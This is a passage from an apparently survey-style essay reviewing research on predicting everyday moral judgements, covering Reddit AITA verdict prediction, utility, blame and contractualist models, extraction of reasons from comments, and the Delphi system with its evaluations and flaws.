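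The paper blames long posts, which it cut off at 512 tokens, noisy labels, and posts that leave readers to draw their own conclusions. It suggests replacing the yes-or-no label with a score based on a post's top comments, which would be a step towards predicting the distribution of verdicts. It also found a trace of the leakage that Lourie and colleagues avoided by using the bot's copies. In a sample of 5,000 posts, 35% of those containing the word "edit" had a verdict against the narrator, well above the usual rate. BERT didn't learn this clue, but a better model might have learned it and so appeared to understand the quarrels.

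The same paper reports 86% accuracy for comments, and Botzer and colleagues reached 89%, both on a different task. Their programs read a comment and work out whether its writer blames the narrator, which is fairly easy when the comment is something like "you should have told her months ago". These programs are useful for labelling threads or studying forums that have no verdict tags, but an agent can't use them to predict how people will react to a story that nobody has commented on.

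*‘Am I the Bad One’?* (Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel, 2022) reported much better results for predicting the crowd's judgement, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.77. On this scale 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and the 62% classifier would get about 0.2. The gap could come from the choice of posts as easily as from the choice of model. A dataset of clear-cut cases, for instance, is much easier to predict than one that includes the 8–7 votes. Accuracy on AITA posts therefore means little without the ceiling for the same posts, which researchers can estimate for their own data with the Allen Institute for AI's *What's the BEST performance on your data?*.

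### Predicting one person's verdict

The BEST ceiling applies only to models without information about who is voting. A model that could identify one commenter as strict about money and another as always defending parents could in principle do better than the oracle. One person's reaction might also matter more to an agent's task than the community's, for example when the user wants to skip a friend's wedding.

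*Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* tried this with the more active commenters in its dataset. The models received a post's title and some information about the commenter, usually drawn from that person's comments on other posts. One method averaged numerical summaries of those comments, and another put a random selection of them before the title.

The models mainly learned how the forum had judged each post in their training data, which didn't help them predict verdicts on new posts. When the researchers divided the verdicts at random into training and test sets, the best model predicted 86% of the test verdicts correctly, but most of the test posts had also appeared in training with other people's verdicts attached. Accuracy stayed at 86% when they tested the models on new commenters but familiar posts. On new posts, it fell to between 66.5% and 69.6%, slightly below the 71%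 that always answering NTA would achieve.

The paper also concludes that personal information helps most in conflicts between relatives and least in those between strangers or colleagues. Predictions were better for family conflicts, but every model compared used some information about the commenter, so family conflicts may just be easier to predict, with or without that information.

*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) included the missing comparison. On new posts, a model with no information about the commenter was right 67.0% of the time. Adding the commenter's five past comments most similar to the post raised this to 71.4%. Using five random comments, or everything the person had written, hardly helped. Using comments in which people mentioned their age, gender or identity gave 67.4%. At least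 for these models, what someone had said about similar quarrels was more useful for predicting their judgement than what they had disclosed about their age, gender or identity.

The improvement is real but small, and about 70% of the verdicts in the data were NTA anyway. An assistant with access to years of messages from a friend would have more information than five Reddit comments provide, but none of these studies tested such an assistant. Henderson and colleagues also worry that someone could use a model of another person's views to present a conflict in a way that provokes as much or as little opposition as possible. They discourage using such models in place of asking people.

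### Later work on predicting distributions

Since Scruples, researchers have found ways to predict how opinion divides with fewer resources. Lourie and colleagues had already adjusted their models after training by temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number before the softmax. This makes an overconfident model less confident, but it can't change which verdict the model ranks first. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises the usual way of choosing that number, which assumes that each example has one correct label. If people disagree, the adjustment should aim to match the actual share of people who gave each verdict.

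*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) did this for a related task, rating the severity of cyberbullying comments. It took a model trained on majority labels and fitted a correction with 12 adjustable numbers to the annotators' label shares. This closed 67% of the gap between the original model and the best possible score. Also training the model on the full shares closed 70%. If moral verdicts behave the same way, anyone with a decent model and a modest number of cases with many votes can get most of the benefit of predicting distributions. It would also explain why the training methods differed so little in Scruples, where every model had already been corrected in this way.

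Training a model on the share of people who gave each answer can still help. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small language model on Americans' answers to survey questions about topics such as politics and religion. The error was measured by how much probability would have to move between answers, and how far, for the prediction to match the real result. On questions the model hadn't seen, training reduced the error from 0.22 to 0.13, while using the best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. The training carried over better to topics that were more closely related. A model that has learned how people divide over weddings may therefore be of little use for predicting how they divide over the use of an office fridge.

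The closest successor to Scruples is a dataset of 1,618 AITA dilemmas from late 2024, with about 32 judgements each. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the posts to disguise their origin, then asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. The models' split of verdicts was close to the human split when people agreed, but not when people were divided, because the models kept giving the same verdict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found the same pattern in decisions about allocating scarce resources.

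Combining all ten models gave the best predictions, which differed from the actual shares by an average of 22 percentage points. This is only slightly better than always predicting 50%, which would be off by about 25 points on average because Russo and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, from evenly split to unanimous.

To improve on this, they made each simulated voter care about different things. They extracted the values that commenters mentioned in their explanations, such as honesty or compassion, and grouped them into 60 types. Then they used a Dirichlet distribution to describe how often each value comes up in dilemmas on a given topic. (In Scruples, the Dirichlet distribution is over verdicts instead.) For each simulated voter, they drew a few values with weights and told the language model to judge the dilemma by them. The average gap fell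 from 22 points to 8, and on the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. Profiles based on moral foundations theory didn't improve the predictions.

The result for divided dilemmas proves little by itself, since always predicting 50% would also be about five points off there. The overall error of 8 points is much more impressive, because always predicting 50% would fail badly on dilemmas where people agree. That error may even be too low, since with 32 votes and 32 simulated answers, chance alone would put a perfect model about ten points off on an evenly split story. Russo and colleagues also built the profiles from explanations across the whole dataset, including the dilemmas they used to test the method. A test on dilemmas not used to build the profiles would show how much of the improvement carries over to new ones.

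## Models that represent the reasons behind a judgement

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people would blame the user for cancelling on the wedding. The user will probably ask what would lower that number, such as phoning instead of texting, explaining that a child is ill, or finding another driver for the guest who needed a lift. A model that predicts only verdicts can't identify which fact would change them. The assistant could rewrite the story and run the model again to see whether the prediction changes, but it would have to guess which facts to try, and the prediction might change because of the new wording rather than the new fact.

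Other models include the reasons explicitly. Some add up the values at stake in each option, some calculate blame, some search for terms everyone could accept, and some collect the reasons people give in AITA comments.

### Adding up what is at stake

The self-driving car model that Sivill adapted comes from *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018). The model takes a pair of outcomes from the Moral Machine, each with a count of the characters who would survive. A table converts the characters into 18 abstract features, so that an old man counts as male, old and human. As in Sivill's version, an option's utility is the sum of its features weighted by the person's values, $u(\text{option}) = w \cdot F(\text{option})$, and the logistic function turns the difference between the two utilities into the probability of choosing one option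 over the other.

The same arithmetic works for an ordinary dilemma. Suppose someone assigns a utility of −1.0 to breaking a promise and −0.4 to accepting a personal loss (both numbers are invented). The difference is 0.6 in favour of accepting the loss, so they will do so with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or about 0.65. The utilities also show what would change the choice. If the loss had a utility of −1.5 instead, the probability would fall to 0.38, and the two options would be equally likely if the loss were as bad as the broken promise.

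In symbols, the assumption that person $i$'s weights are scattered around a group's average is

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Here $w^g$ is the group's average weights, and $\Sigma^g$ describes how much its members differ and which weights tend to vary together. The estimate for a new person starts at the group's average and moves away from it as that person makes choices. Learning about one weight also helps estimate others, since someone who highly values saving infants probably also highly values saving pregnant women.

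To test this, Kim and colleagues took 13 choices from each of 10,000 people and used the first eight to predict the other five. The predictions improved as they fitted the model to larger groups, from 4 people to 128, while those of a version that treated each person separately did not improve. In a separate American sample, people took longer over choices that the model put close to 50%, so a prediction near 50% seems to indicate a choice that people find hard.

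Sivill's main worry was the assumption that people's weights form a bell curve. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated populations in which that assumption was false and compared the hierarchical model with a neural network that assumes nothing about the distribution. The network predicted better when the weights were skewed, even though the researchers had given the hierarchical model the true group averages. But the network learned only about the group, because adjusting it with eight answers from a particular person made no significant difference. An assistant will often have less evidence than that about a user's friend. Every simulated participant chose by Kim and colleagues' formula, so the comparison can't show whether real people do.

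Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, modelled about 15.2 million real decisions from the Moral Machine. Their starting model had 22 adjustable numbers: a value for each type of character, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of choices. A neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers predicted 76.8%. To find out what the network had learned, the researchers looked for the dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, worked out what the simple model was missing, added it and repeated the comparison.

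The simple model was compared with the network rather than with the raw data because the largest errors in raw data are often flukes. For example, 99.4% of 649 participants in one dilemma chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats, but no more than 25.5% chose to kill the humans in 44 similar dilemmas.

The disagreements with the network were more informative. If a person was crossing illegally, and saving them meant swerving into an animal crossing legally, the simple model often added up the two penalties and sacrificed the person, whereas most participants saved the person. The researchers added a rule that humans come before animals, then found that it needed an exception for criminals. In a later experiment, people were less willing to save a criminal than other humans when the alternative was a dog. After four rounds, the readable model also predicted 76.8% of choices.

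This is good evidence that a model can be readable without losing accuracy, at least when the experimenters have already listed everything that could matter. The network's 42 inputs described each dilemma completely. Before anyone could apply such a model to an AITA post, a program would have to work out who had promised what to whom.

### Inferring how much someone minds

An assistant that writes to a friend needs to know the friend's values, and usually it can only infer them from what the friend has done. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes experiments on how people make such inferences. In the basic task, a person can earn extra money by giving an anonymous stranger extra electric shocks. If the extra money is $\Delta m$ and the extra number of shocks is $\Delta s$, the value of the harmful option is

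$$V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

where $\kappa$ is the person's harm aversion. Someone with a $\kappa$ of 0.3 will usually accept one more shock to the stranger for anything over 0.43 units of money. Someone with a $\kappa$ of 0.7 will want at least 2.33 units, more than five times as much. On average, people were more averse to shocking the stranger than to being shocked themselves.

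Siegel and colleagues then asked participants to predict the choices of two people whose prices differed by about that much, and showed them the actual choice after each guess. The researchers modelled each participant as having an estimate of the other person's $\kappa$ and some uncertainty about it. A wrong guess shifts the estimate more when the uncertainty is greater. This model accounted for 87% of the variation in participants' predictions in the laboratory and 76% online.

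Participants were less certain about the person who harmed others for little money, and changed their minds about that person more readily. They showed no such difference when they judged skilled and unskilled basketball players. Yu and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty could make bad people easier to forgive.

An assistant could use the same method to estimate how much a friend minds late cancellations from how the friend reacted to earlier ones, but the evidence would be much worse. Each choice in the experiment reveals a value on a known scale, whereas a friend who replied "no worries" last time may not have minded or may have been polite.

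### From harm to blame

Blame depends on more than the amount of harm done. Suppose the user promises a guest a lift to the wedding and then cancels, and the guest misses it. The guest's anger will depend on whether the cancellation caused this (there may have been a train), whether the user meant to strand anyone, whether the user could have foreseen the result, and whether there was a justification such as a sick child. Yu and colleagues name consequences, intention and causation as features that research on moral judgement has concentrated on. *The Blame Game* (Xi and Singh, 2023) adds foreseeability, citing a theory by Malle and colleagues.

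Experiments with shocks and money can measure some of these effects separately. In one, participants judged how blameworthy other people were for choosing to shock someone for money, with the number of shocks and the profit varied independently. Blame rose with the number of shocks and fell with the profit, as if a larger gain partly justified the harm. Participants who were more averse to harming others gave more weight to the pain and less to the profit. In another experiment, both pain and profit had a larger effect on blame when the person choosing was generally willing to harm others for little money, which a model with one fixed weight for each fact could not reproduce.

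Everyone in these experiments knows how many shocks they are choosing, so no harm is accidental and we can learn little from them about intention or foresight. A finding by Agrawal and colleagues from the Moral Machine is more helpful. People were less willing to save pedestrians who were crossing illegally, but they partly excused groups made up only of children. The excuse disappeared if the group included an adult. This pattern makes sense if people think that children may not know they are doing wrong, and no model that just adds up a value for each character can reproduce it. In a new experiment, three of the four effects the researchers had predicted were statistically significant.

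Applying a blame model to a real quarrel is harder. A program would have to infer intention and foresight from one party's account, and that party has a motive to deny foresight, for example by writing "I had no idea she was counting on me."

### What the parties would agree to

Some acts seem wrong even though they don't noticeably harm anyone. For example, one person who doesn't vote will almost never change an election. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) argue that people judge such acts partly by universalisation, which means imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to do them. In their test, as described in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this research, someone wants to fish in a lake with a new kind of hook. If only a few people use it, they all benefit, but if more than a certain number do, the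 fish population collapses.

Suppose the lake can withstand five of these hooks. Universalisation permits someone to use one if three people want to, because the lake could withstand all three, but forbids it if twenty want to. This holds even if only one person ends up using the hook in either case, so a model that adds up the actual harm would treat the two cases alike. Both adults and children made judgements that fitted universalisation.

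Universalisation is one form of contractualism, the view that acts are permissible if they follow principles that people could agree on. Universalisation takes time and a lot of information, according to *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022). Virtual bargaining can take even more, because it requires simulating the agreement that the particular people involved would reach.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that AI systems choose between methods according to what each costs and how accurate it is. A system could consult the people themselves about a new and serious conflict, simulate a bargain when consultation is impractical, and follow a ready-made rule for routine matters. To measure how good an arrangement $x$ is, the paper uses the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain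 compared with not cooperating:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Suppose the user is going to miss the wedding anyway, and the alternative to cooperating is to stay away without saying anything. A text message might be worth 6 to the user and 1 to the friend. A phone call, with an offer to find the stranded guest another lift, might be worth 4 and 3. Both add up to 7, but the products are 6 and 12, so the phone call is better, because multiplying favours arrangements that leave nobody with very little.

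The choice of baseline matters a great deal. If the user had promised to come, the friend could reasonably insist on comparing every option with the user coming. Cancelling would then leave the friend worse off, however politely the user did it, and there might be no arrangement that left both better off.

To choose between methods, the system subtracts each method's cost from the product it expects. If following a rule would give a product of 10 at a cost of 1, and simulating a bargain would give 12 at a cost of 4, the rule wins by 9 to 8. Doubling every utility and every cost only changes the units, so it shouldn't affect the choice. But with two people, it quadruples the products while only doubling the costs, so the simulation wins by 40 to 38. Levine and colleagues present the formula as just one way to express their idea, so this problem doesn't refute the idea, but designers would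 need a principled way to compare the benefits with the costs.

In another experiment in the 2025 paper, simple prompting encouraged a language model to trade effort against accuracy when choosing how to reason. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) instead represents the bargain as an exchange of competing reasons. It draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that a valid principle is one that nobody could reasonably reject. This approach seems better suited to everyday quarrels, because people can usually explain why they object but can't put a number on the utility they would lose.

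All of these methods share a weakness in that the system has to supply the views of people who aren't there. If a simulated friend is easier to persuade than the real one, it will accept arrangements that the real friend would refuse.

### Finding reasons in forum text

Forum posts and comments contain far more reasons than researchers could list by hand. A simple way to start is to find the words that carry moral weight. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral Association Graph*, used data from volunteers who had read a word and given the first words that came to mind. A word's score is the share of these responses that appear in a list of 1,705 moral words:

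$$\text{MAG}(c) = \frac{\text{moral responses to } c}{\text{all responses to } c}$$

If 25 out of 100 responses to "cigarette" were words such as "bad" or "killer", the word's score would be 0.25. Averaging the scores of the words in a text gives a rough measure of whether the text raises a moral issue. On Reddit comments, this measure correlated with people's labels at 0.48, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for an older model based on word meanings. The method needs no training, and the associations suggest why people might object to something (for cigarettes, they include "cancer" and "stink"). But it doesn't measure who is right, so "she kept her promise" and "she broke her promise" would probably get similar scores.

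Xi and Singh looked for wording that went with blame in 32,696 AITA posts. For each post, they measured features such as how often the narrator acts or is acted upon, which emotions appear in the descriptions of each party, and how much the narrator hedges. A logistic regression on these features predicted verdicts with an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.72 for BERT and 0.50 for random guessing. Without the features that describe the people, F1 fell to 0.49. So the readable features capture much, but not all, of what BERT uses. The posts were easier than usual, because the researchers kept only those where the flair matched the majority of commenters.

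The odds of blame were 1.93 times as high for each one-unit increase in how often the narrator was the one acting. If this feature is a share between 0 and 1, as the description suggests, one unit is the difference between never acting and always acting, and an increase from 40% to 60% would raise the odds by only about 14%. Words expressing sadness about the narrator were associated with much less blame, probably in part because sad things had happened to those narrators. This association alone is not a good reason for an assistant to advise users to sound sadder.

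*Morality in the mundane* looks for reasons in the comments instead. The researchers trained a network on 72,808 comments with scores above 100 to tell whether each one blamed the narrator. The network uses grammar as well as meaning, which helps it determine whether a phrase like "low empathy" describes the narrator or somebody else. Its F1 was 86.4%, compared with 83.1% for BERT alone. The researchers then measured how much each word contributed to the prediction and kept the most important words, which they call rationales.

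To check the rationales, the researchers deleted them and ran the network again. Agreement with its original predictions fell to an F1 of 39%, compared with 84% when they deleted words at random. The network's predictions therefore depend on the rationales, but this doesn't show that the rationales were the commenters' reasons, and nobody asked people whether they were. Training also rewarded the network for choosing words from a moral dictionary, so we would expect it to choose moral words. Some of the other words it chose are hard to recognise as reasons, such as "curly" and "meat" in comments on posts about work.

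Quotations are more direct evidence, because the commenter chose them. *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives* analyses 175,988 comments on 24,672 posts whose commenters had quoted sentences from the story. Commenters quoted about one sentence in five. The researchers matched each sentence with similar events in ATOMIC, a database of common sense that includes how people tend to see someone based on what they do. For example, people tend to see someone who forces others to do things as controlling.

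For the common events that commenters tended to quote, such as threatening someone, the odds of quotation were 1.4 to 3.3 times as high. Commenters were less likely to quote plain facts, such as when something happened. They often quoted sentences about being bullied, even though these were associated with less blame for the person bullied. With a reliable version of this method, an assistant could show users which sentence of a draft people are likely to quote. The researchers measured only associations and didn't test how well they could predict quotations in new posts. Commenters may also quote a sentence to dismiss it.

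### Turning comments into logic

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses the reasons in the comments to decide the verdict. GPT-5.1 reads each top-level comment and extracts yes-or-no answers to four questions: whether the narrator did harm, meant to, showed empathy and apologised. It also rates the comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities. For the questions about harm and intent, the comment's weight is

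$$(\text{justification} + \text{deliberation}) \times \text{freedom from bias}$$

and for empathy and apology, the first two terms are ethical principle and fairness. A program called Z3 then finds the set of answers that overrules the least total weight. Finally, a fixed table turns the answers into a verdict. If there was no harm, the verdict is NTA, and if the harm was intentional, it is YTA. Accidental harm leads to NAH if the narrator showed empathy or apologised, and otherwise to ESH.

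The advantage is that anyone can see which answer produced the verdict. In one thread, the narrator called someone a creep and slammed a door. The top comment cleared the narrator, but several well-argued comments pointed out that the other person was autistic. Those comments carried more weight, and the verdict became YTA ("you're the asshole").

However, the logic does less than it appears to. Z3 is useful when there are rules connecting the answers, such as "nobody can intend a harm that didn't happen". Munir and colleagues include no such rules, so Z3 settles each question separately in favour of the side with more weight. This is a weighted vote. (They write that one expert comment with a weight of 50 would defeat ten poor ones with a weight of 5 each, but it would only tie with them.)

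Voting on each question separately can also produce a verdict that most commenters reject. Suppose three comments have equal weight:

| Comment | Harm? | Intended? | Apologised? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | YTA |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | NAH |
| C | No | Yes | No | NTA |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | No | YTA |

Two of the three commenters think the narrator did nothing wrong, but the system still finds the narrator guilty.

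This may partly explain the main result, which is that the system changed the verdict on 372 of 600 posts (62%), most often from NTA to YTA. Munir and colleagues interpret these changes as better reasoning correcting a lenient crowd. But most narrators acted on purpose, and none of the four questions is about whether they were justified. The table is meant to count only unjustified harm, so the verdicts depend on GPT-5.1 applying that definition. If a commenter thinks the narrator hurt the salesperson's feelings but was entitled to, and GPT-5.1 records "harm", that comment becomes a vote for YTA.

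The 62% is also measured against the top comment, on posts chosen because commenters disagreed. Counting the commenters on each side would have changed some of those verdicts too, but the researchers don't report how many. Three reviewers judged 50 of the posts and agreed with the system 86% of the time. With so few posts, the true figure could easily be between about 74% and 93%. The reviewers couldn't see Reddit's verdict, but it is unclear whether they could see the system's, and seeing it would have made agreement more likely.

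### Accuracy, explanation and work by hand

These models do different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Where researchers also tested a less readable model on the same task, comparing the two is more useful.

| Model | Task | Result | Less readable model | What people built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Predict whom people save in a crash | 76.8% accuracy | 76.8% | The features, the rules and their exceptions |
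| Yu and colleagues | Model guesses about another person's choices | 87% of variation in the laboratory | – | The equation and the two quantities in it |
| Xi and Singh | Predict the verdict from a post | F1 of 0.65 | 0.72 | Word lists and the roles of the parties |
| *Morality in the mundane* | Read the verdict in a comment | F1 of 86.4% | 83.1% | A moral dictionary and the use of grammar |
| Munir and colleagues | Decide the verdict from all the comments | 86% agreement on 50 posts | – | Four questions, the weights and the verdict table |

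Making a model readable does not reduce its performance in the Moral Machine, where researchers control every fact, but it lowers F1 by seven points on real posts. Added structure made the network in *Morality in the mundane* more accurate, but it is still a neural network, and its rationales show only which words it relied on. Utility models show most clearly what would change a verdict, because one can change a number and recalculate, but they are also the furthest from being able to read a story in ordinary language.

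The contractualist models aren't in the table because the research covered here didn't test them on forum verdicts. They need the most information about the people involved, but they are the only ones designed to find something both sides could accept, which is often what a user in a dispute wants.

It makes sense to have a language model extract the facts from a story and a small, readable model weigh them. Munir and colleagues have built something like this, using GPT-5.1 for the extraction. When people checked 400 of the extractions, 81% matched their own reading, and in 7% GPT-5.1 had attributed something to the wrong person. A readable model can't correct such mistakes, but it does make them easier to find.

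### Did the reasons cause the verdicts?

AITA requires commenters to explain their verdicts, so even people who decide by instinct have to come up with a reason, and some will borrow one from the top comment. A model trained on comments can't distinguish these reasons from the ones that led to a verdict, because the verdict and the reason appear together in the comment.

There is some evidence that people adjust their view of the facts to suit their choice. In the Moral Machine, participants tended to save women over men and athletes over large people. Some dilemmas had no crossing signal, so participants could not tell who was crossing illegally. When the car was heading for someone they were less inclined to save, they responded almost as if that person were crossing illegally, but when it was heading for someone they favoured, they treated the missing signal as about halfway between legal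 and illegal. A new experiment confirmed this pattern.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants who already wanted to save one person assumed that the other was at fault. They inferred this from the participants' choices, so it is only a conjecture. If it is right, a participant could sincerely give "he was probably jaywalking" as a reason even though it played little part in the decision.

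Experiments that change the facts avoid this problem. Yu and colleagues' finding that blame rose with the number of shocks doesn't depend on how participants would have explained their answers. But each experiment can vary only a few facts, whereas commenters mention thousands.

Researchers could combine the two by using comments to decide which facts to test. They could remove a fact that many commenters mention and ask new people to judge either the original story or the edited one. In the salesperson story, they might delete the uniform and the flyers, so that the narrator no longer knows why the visitor has come. If more people blamed the narrator in the edited story, that fact would have affected the verdict. If the verdicts stayed the same, commenters who cited the uniform may have been defending a view they would have held anyway.

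An assistant can still use a reason that someone came up with after making the judgement. The reason helps predict what the person will say, and any reply will have to address it. But dealing with the stated complaint may not make the person less angry. If a friend objects to being told by text that the user isn't coming, but is really hurt by the absence, a phone call won't help much.

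## Delphi, and whether predicting moral opinion amounts to moral guidance

Delphi was the largest early attempt at a general model of everyday moral judgement. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and anybody could type in an action and get a verdict such as "It's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, by its makers Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), reports that the public sent it more than four million queries. Delphi also started an argument about whether a program that predicts moral opinion is giving moral guidance.

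### What went into Delphi

Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues started with a version of Google's T5 model that had extra training on common-sense questions, then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million examples they pooled from existing datasets.

| Source | Examples | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 971,620 | Actions to judge |
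| Social Chemistry | 477,514 | Claims to accept or reject |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Good and bad actions in short stories |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Pairs of actions to compare |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Social media posts, some of them offensive |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Short, clear-cut cases |

Social Chemistry supplied 87% of the examples. It contains only 292,000 rules of thumb, which Jiang and colleagues turned into about 1.45 million examples by rephrasing them as questions, adding details of the situation or reversing the judgement. The total number of examples therefore overstates how many separate judgements people made.

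The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), names only the other four sources in its main text but includes Scruples as a fifth in its methods. In the earlier paper, the researchers report that they used only comparisons from the Scruples Dilemmas, which made up 1.7% of the training examples. They left this task out of their main results because they didn't intend people to use Delphi for comparisons. The training data therefore contain none of AITA's votes. Many of the situations come from the forum, but crowd workers supplied the judgements, and most of these workers were educated, white Americans.

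Delphi accepts two main kinds of input. For an action, such as "ignoring a phone call from my friend", it outputs one of three classes (good, discretionary or bad) and a few words of text, in this case "It's rude". "Discretionary" means the choice is up to the person. For a claim, such as "we should not pay women and men equally", it outputs agreement or disagreement and a short reply, in this case "No, we should". Extra context often changes the answer sensibly. For example, if "with whom I just had a fight" is added to the phone call input, Delphi outputs "It's reasonable".

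### What 92.8% accuracy means

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's judgements were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the day. The 92.8% is an average over two tests in which three crowd workers looked at each answer and decided whether it was plausible. This is an easier standard than predicting what a particular person said, because "It's rude" and "It's understandable" could both be plausible answers about the same phone call. The 60.2% comes from a different test, an automatic comparison with the recorded labels. Scores from the automatic test alone give a fairer picture:

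| | Good, discretionary or bad | Bad or not bad | Accept or reject a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples | 49.9% | 68.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-3 with no examples | 41.7% | 52.3% | 68.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 40.6% | 66.1% | 50.0% |

The 98% for claims is less impressive than it looks, because the model mostly has to detect which judgements have been reversed. Jiang and colleagues made about half of the claims by automatically reversing a rule, for example by changing "it is kind" to "it is rude" in a sentence about protecting people's feelings. When the model has to separate good actions from optional ones, it gets about one in five wrong.

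GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage because it received at most 30 examples of the task, while Delphi had 1.4 million from the same collection as the test. The journal version adds GPT-4, which scored 79.5% without any examples. All of these models are now long outdated, so the more lasting question is whether AI systems need what Jiang and colleagues call a "moral textbook". Their results suggest that a much smaller one might be enough. Training on 0.1% of the data, about 1,400 examples, gave 86.9% accuracy, and the full collection raised this only to 93.2%. Most of the necessary knowledge probably came from the model's earlier training on ordinary text.

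A test on 259 situations that the researchers wrote themselves is better evidence that Delphi could handle something new. It was right about 88.7% of them, and GPT-3 about 75.4% at best. (Jiang and colleagues report a lead of 16.1 points, but that is over GPT-3 with 30 examples, which did worse here than GPT-3 with three.)

### Errors and repairs

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's website easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Other errors were merely odd, such as calling it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but "wasteful" to spend $15 billion. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* mentions that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Delphi also had trouble with questions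 about the law. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes its makers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Delphi also called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there find it offensive.

To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every rejection as an error. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences, but 6.1% of those about economic groups such as rich, poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rejection rate fell to 0.2%. So some of the rejections may have reflected how the world is, with homeless people often unable to exercise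 their rights, more than opinions about what they deserve.

The researchers tried two fixes. For one, Delphi+, they took 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three crowd workers check and correct each answer. Training on the corrections reduced the rejections from 1.3% to 0.7%.

DelphiHybrid adds explicit rules. A program splits a sentence into parts, rewords it, and collects Delphi's judgement of each version. It adds judgements from ten principles, such as "do not kill", based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert. Then it looks for contradictions and decides which judgements to drop. If $x_i$ is 1 for a judgement that the program keeps and 0 for one that it drops, the program maximises

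$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

The second sum covers pairs of judgements that contradict each other, and each $x_{ij}$ can be 1 only if the program drops at least one of the pair. Delphi's judgement of the original sentence has a weight of 3, and each judgement from a rule has a weight of 1. Suppose Delphi labels a massacre "for the greater good" as acceptable and four rule-based judgements label it as wrong. If the program keeps all five judgements, the score is 7 from the weights alone, since no contradiction is resolved. Keeping only Delphi's judgement also gives 7 (3 for its weight and 4 for the resolved contradictions). Keeping only the four rule-based judgements gives 8, so the program drops Delphi's judgement. With three rule-based judgements instead of four, there would be a tie. After choosing which judgements to keep, the program takes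 a majority vote among them.

DelphiHybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on extreme cases from the website and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. It also lets people see which rule a judgement came from and change a rule they disagree with.

### Which moral theory its answers resemble

In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) turned three standard questionnaires about morality into queries to test whether the original Delphi's answers followed a moral theory, even though nobody had given it one. Delphi's answers ranked individual autonomy above religion and community, and care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. It accepted every item based on impartial beneficence, the utilitarian principle that everyone's welfare counts equally, but none based on instrumental harm, the principle that one may harm some people for a greater good.

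Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers resemble the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, much like the people who labelled its data. This is plausible, but their ranking of how much weight Delphi gives to care, fairness and other moral values is shaky. In half of the questionnaire used for the ranking, Delphi agreed with every statement, so the researchers had to compare how firmly it rejected mild denials such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history." Delphi doesn't treat words like "sometimes" as people do, which may explain some of the ranking.

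Delphi's answers to short stories fitted the pattern less well. It rated diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five as acceptable, though Fraser and colleagues had expected the opposite. It rated pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar as wrong, along with eight other sacrifices of one person for many. It also rated a family as wrong for eating their dog after a car had killed it, though people whose morality centres on autonomy and harm usually don't condemn this.

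The most damaging result for Delphi as a model of moral opinion came from 16 stories about strange but harmless behaviour, such as putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. Delphi judged the behaviour wrong in 11 of them, though people had given them an average of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4.

### Can an average of opinions be a guide?

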